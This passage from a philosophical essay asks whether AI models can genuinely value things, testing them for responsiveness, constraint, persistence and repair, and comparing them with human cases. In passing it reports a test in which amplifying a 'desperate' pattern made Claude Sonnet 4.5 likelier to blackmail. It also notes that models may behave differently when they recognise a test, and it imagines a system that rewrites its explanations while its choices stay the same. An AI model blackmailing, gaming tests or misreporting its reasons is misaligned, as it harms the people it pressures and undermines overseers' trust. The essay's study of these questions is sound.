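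Constraint is most informative when acting on the value means giving something up. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) take up the philosopher John Rawls's distinction between citizens who act from principles of justice and citizens who comply only while it suits them. They argue that the first group matters because they keep to the principles reliably, even when they would gain by breaking them. They suggest testing an AI system by putting it in the majority in some democratic process, then in the minority, and seeing whether it applies the same principles. For Alder, the researcher could raise the price of the kinder eggs. Alder needn't buy them at every price, since people give up things they value too, but if Alder would switch to save one cent, the value hardly constrains Alder's choices.

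Testing for persistence addresses a weakness in the choice-blindness tests on models, in which the models could reread their earlier answers. Agreement within a conversation may be little more than agreement with the earlier text, which a fresh conversation removes. Long conversations are a further test. Zare cites work by Kovač and colleagues, who found that the rank order of the values models express becomes less stable as conversations lengthen.

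In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires, because slightly rewording a question can make a model behave very differently. They reply that each session may produce a separate agent, so that an agent playing chess wants to win and has no interest in poetry, or that a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, may explain all the different behavior.

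Neither reply would lend much support to Alder's claim to value animal welfare. An agent that lasts for one short conversation hardly has time to care about anything in a lasting way, and an agent whose stable goal is to please the user values approval, or something like it, more than the welfare of hens. The first reply works better for agents with long memories. Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that we talk to virtual entities tied to threads of conversational memory, and a thread could in principle continue for months.

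Some agents store their goals as text, which makes persistence harder to apply. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) discusses agents in a simulated town called Smallville. One agent's initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent invited every resident, asked what activities they would like, and worked their suggestions into the plan. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think the best candidate for the agent's desire is the sentence in its memory that states this goal, because the program feeds that sentence into the agent's planning.

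Deleting the sentence would remove the desire, if it is one, rather than test whether it persists, so the researcher should hide the agent's earlier answers but leave its stored goals alone. Yet Zare holds that values must be more than instructions one could swap by changing a prompt. An engineer could replace the party with a funeral, and nothing else in the agent, as described, would lead it back to the party. If someone could erase Ines's belief that Ruth matters to her, her memories, habits and feelings would soon lead her back to it. The party planner may well have a desire, but the rest of the agent supports it much less than the rest of a person supports a typical human value.

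### Repairing the choice

*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) describes a way to make a model's explanation true by changing the model's answer. A second model identifies every consideration in the question that the explanation leaves out, deletes them, and asks the first model the shortened question. If gender influenced a choice between two nurses but the explanation didn't mention it, the first model has to choose again without knowing either nurse's gender. The method works only if the second model removes the right considerations and the first model's explanation credits the same considerations both times.

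This corrects conduct, whereas Helen's twin corrects only her account of her conduct. But it isn't evidence that the model values fairness, because the correction comes from outside the model. An orchestra might similarly hold auditions behind a screen without its conductor becoming any less biased. It would be evidence of valuing fairness if the model discovered the pattern in its own choices and asked for the correction.

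Repair shouldn't be a requirement, since Rafael wouldn't meet it. But repairing a conflict once it comes to light should count in an agent's favor, unless the agent does so by ceasing to care.

### Four cases

| | Responsiveness | Constraint | Persistence | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice-blind voter, on free homework help | Untested | Untested | Her altered opinion lasts at least a week | Untested |
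| Huckleberry Finn, on Jim | Yes | Yes, at great cost | Yes | No |
| Woman with dementia, on her family | Yes | With help | Yes | No |
| Birch, on animal welfare | Almost none | No | Only in what it says | Only in its story |

A week after an experimenter tricked the voter into opposing free homework help, she still leaned that way, even though she couldn't reread her earlier answer. So the fact that an opinion lasts a week doesn't show that it is deeply held, or even that it was originally hers. We would learn more by telling her that homework help greatly improves poor children's reading. If she then changed her mind, she would be responding to facts about children's education, and the trick would have changed only her view of how to improve that education.

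Huck creates a problem for the wording of such a test. If researchers considered only the values that an agent states, they would look for his respect for property in slaves, find that he didn't act on it when it mattered, and miss his affection for Jim. They should therefore start with any value that seems to explain what the agent does, and treat the agent's own description as one clue to what that value is. Huck's affection does well on this test, since it stops him from reporting Jim. He never repairs his moral theory, but he doesn't need to in order to value Jim, whom he protects even though he expects to go to hell for it.

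The woman with dementia does surprisingly well on persistence. Like a model in a fresh conversation, she can't recall what she said before, so if she frets on Monday and again on Thursday because her daughter is late, she isn't trying to match her earlier behavior.

To address Birch, we have to extend the invented example. Suppose the system praises animal welfare in every new conversation, ignores the overcrowded sheds in the appendix, and apologizes and rewrites its explanations when shown the researcher's results. Its talk is persistent and it readily repairs its story, but its choices stay the same throughout, so it has no good claim to value animal welfare.

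### Whether ordinary people would pass

People often misjudge what drives their choices, so the additions might again exclude them. But the evidence is less discouraging than the stockings study suggests. In the studies reported in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, people chose between options with several features and said how much weight they had given each feature. Their answers correlated with the weights that best fitted their choices at between 0.57 and 0.86, depending on the study. Decision scientists had predicted that people would do substantially worse.

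Parents did less well when choosing schools. *Parental rights or parental wrongs* found that two ways of measuring the weight parents gave to a school's features had an average correlation of only 0.39. About 16 percent of their choices would have been different if they had followed the weights they stated. The researchers considered this too high, but even after allowing for chance matches, the agreement between stated weights and choices was three quarters of the way from chance to perfect.

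These studies measure how well people know their own priorities, which is not quite what responsiveness requires. A father who says that test scores matter most, but chooses by how happy the children look, has misdescribed himself. His choices still respond to the children's happiness, so he may value it. People are more likely to fail the test of constraint, as in the case of the professors who overestimated how many student emails they answered.

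A fixed pass mark would therefore be a mistake. Researchers could instead start with people whose valuing nobody doubts, such as devoted parents, and measure how much their choices respond to facts about their children. This would give a human range to compare other agents with. If devoted parents scored far below Alder, researchers should conclude that the measure had missed something about parents.

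### A pattern put there by training

If a developer trained a model until it did well on all four additions, a critic could say that it was still only imitating an agent that values things. One reason is that the pattern came from outside the model. Shkolnikov compares a model to a person who reads out a misleading script. The listener may be deceived, but the strategy came from the script. He argues that a model has not independently developed an objective if a prompt or training supplied it.

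He is right about independence, but it is too much to require of a value. Ines's mother taught her to keep in touch with people, and nobody would say this means Ines doesn't value her friends. Zare doubts that current models have the makings of character, but accepts that values can come from teaching, as human values do, provided they become stable constraints. The script reader differs from Ines because he would read out the opposite if handed another script.

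Researchers can partly test for integration by giving a model another role. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) identified a pattern of internal activity in the model Gemma that tracked how much Gemma preferred a task. The researchers strengthened the pattern on the words describing one task and weakened it on the words describing another. Gemma chose a given task about 1 percent or about 99 percent of the time, depending on which description had the strengthened pattern. A random pattern of the same strength had no effect.

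A layer theorist, who thinks valuing is an inner state behind the dispositions, should welcome this kind of evidence. But Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, notes that removing the pattern left Gemma's ordinary choices almost unchanged, so the pattern can be at most part of what produces them. Strengthening the equivalent pattern in a larger model, Qwen-3.5-122B, had no effect. Gemma's preferences also changed when it adopted a different persona, which makes it look rather like the script reader.

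How much this counts against the model depends on what is supposed to have the preferences. Some philosophers think that mental states in AI systems would belong to the personas, not the underlying model. A change of persona would then introduce a new subject rather than show that the old one was fickle. Williams leans toward seeing the model as playing a part, because an explicit representation of the character seems to control its behavior, much as it would for a person keeping a role in mind. On either view, a persona that stayed the same for months while users tried to dislodge it would be a better candidate for having values than one that lasted only until the next prompt.

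Goldstein and Levinstein raise similar doubts about current agents. Users set the agents' goals, many agents begin each session with no memory, and their behavior may reflect a mix of influences from training and prompts instead of a unified set of desires. Goldstein and Levinstein leave the question open, partly because it is hard to describe agents that plan, write and debug software over many steps without mentioning goals. Their doubts concern how agents are built now, so better memory and more stable training could resolve those doubts.

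A critic who would still call a perfectly stable agent an imitation has to specify what the agent lacks. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar would say that an agent that keeps to a principle across the full range of circumstances acts from that principle, whether or not it is conscious. They don't claim that any present system does this. A layer theorist could require the right kind of inner representation. Many people would say the agent lacks feeling.

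### Models without emotions

Two of Scheffler's four conditions for valuing something are that the valuer is open to feeling emotions about it and experiences those emotions as merited. If these conditions are necessary and models have no emotions, then models value nothing, however well their choices fit together.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's arguments can offer part of a reply. Narrow dispositionalism, as they call it, is the view that beliefs and desires are tendencies to act and think in certain ways and do not require conscious experience. Interpretationism, a related view held by Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, is that an agent has the beliefs and desires that make the best rational sense of its behavior. On both views, the party planner in Smallville would count as wanting a party. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini add that we can imagine someone who acts purely from duty and takes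 no pleasure in it, and that we could know advanced aliens had beliefs and desires without knowing whether they were conscious.

This is a good case that wanting doesn't require feeling, but Scheffler could accept it, since he thinks valuing takes more than desire. If a rainstorm ruins the party and the planner calmly proposes another date, we may still say that it wanted the party, but it is much less clear that it valued the party. Replies that work for desire therefore need a further argument before they apply to valuing. The most promising argument is that Scheffler says valuing "normally" involves his conditions, so a model could be an abnormal case.

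Other theories make feeling part of the mental state. On the hedonic theory of desire, to want something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be the case, so a system that can't feel wants nothing. Schwitzgebel's account of belief includes tendencies to have conscious experiences, so an unfeeling model with all the other tendencies would be a borderline believer. A similar account of valuing would make it a borderline valuer. Chalmers describes models as having "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires," and researchers could likewise speak of "quasi-valuing" to describe what a model does without settling whether it feels anything.

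Models may also have something like emotions. Williams reviews evidence for functional valence, meaning internal states that play the role pleasant and unpleasant feelings play in us, whether or not the system consciously experiences them. Researchers at Anthropic found patterns of activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 corresponding to 171 emotion concepts. Strengthening the pattern for "desperate" made the model more likely to use blackmail in a test. However, the model used the same patterns for its own apparent emotions, the user's emotions and those of characters in stories. Williams thinks the patterns may work more like beliefs about what someone feels than like feelings.

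In another study, Ren and colleagues gave models a command for ending a conversation. Models tended to use it more in conversations of the kind they would say made them less happy. Williams considers this much closer to what unpleasant feelings do, since they make us want to stop whatever causes them. But the effect was much stronger in some models than in others. A model might also both end a conversation and call it sad because it has learned that certain topics are inappropriate.

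Williams concludes that the evidence neither establishes functional valence in language models nor conclusively rules it out. Scheffler adds a further requirement, that emotions seem merited. If Ines learned that Ruth had sent a birthday card that was lost in the post, her hurt should fade. Researchers could test whether an anger-like state in a model fades when the model is told that the state's cause was a mistake. They could also test whether it fades more when the supposed wrong was done to the model than to a character in a story.

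Zare thinks that even this wouldn't be enough without something at stake for the system. An empty battery stops a robot, but a model can ignore or contradict a sentence about its battery being low. Zare allows that text could create real stakes if it limited what the system could do later. Requiring stakes is plausible for fear, but less so for many of the emotions involved in valuing. Ines's worry when Ruth is ill is about Ruth, and it would make sense even if Ines had nothing to lose.

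Anyone who uses the emotion conditions to exclude models must also decide whether Barak values his partnership while he is depressed, when little remains except his word that he does. If his word is enough, a lack of emotion can't by itself exclude a model. Otherwise, he doesn't value the partnership during those months. One could treat him differently from a model because he felt a great deal for Abby in the past and may do so again, and no model has a comparable history. That seems a fair reason, but it changes the requirement from feeling emotion now to feeling it at some time.

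### The same test for people and models

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that we can't fairly demand from machines a proof we can't supply ourselves. They cite Kant's view that people can never be certain whether they acted from duty or merely in accordance with it. In practice we don't demand such proof from one another. Ruth, for example, has never tested whether Ines would still ring if she didn't know a particular fact.

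A model's developer can do something close to that by running the same decision thousands of times with one fact changed, or by altering the model's internal activity, so it's reasonable to expect more test results for a model than for a person. This doesn't raise the standard, because the results are only a better way of finding out the same thing. They can also mislead, since a model may recognize that it is being tested and behave differently.

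Shared biology gives us a reason to start from different assumptions about people and models. Ines knows from her own case that when she worries about a friend, she tends to do things like ring the hospital. Ruth has the same kind of brain and a similar upbringing, so when Ruth says she was worried, Ines has good reason to think that something similar was going on in her. A model has neither the brain nor the upbringing, and it has learned from a great deal of human writing about worry, so it could describe worry convincingly whether or not it had any. If aliens who had never read human writing told us that they missed their friends, their testimony would be better evidence than a model's, even though they would also lack our biology.

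The same standard can give different results for a person and a model, as an example with invented numbers shows. Bayes' rule updates the odds that a claim is true by multiplying them by how many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a person and a model both claim to care about animals, and the odds that this concern guides their choices are 4 to 1 for the person and 1 to 4 for the model. A moving speech is twice as likely from a person whose concern guides her, so it raises her odds to 8 to 1, or 89 percent. The model would give the speech either way, so its odds stay at 1 to 4, or 20 percent. But if the model then passes a removal test that it would be twenty times likelier to pass if the concern were real, its odds rise to 5 to 1, or 83 percent.

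So evidence can override the presumption in people's favor, which is stronger for some claims than for others. Given her biology, the recruiter who preferred Tim can probably feel guilt and affection. But her biology is no evidence that she values fairness, because people with the same biology differ widely in how fairly they treat others. If she and a model both recommend candidates for the same job, we can fairly test both by sending each of them pairs of applications that differ only in the name.
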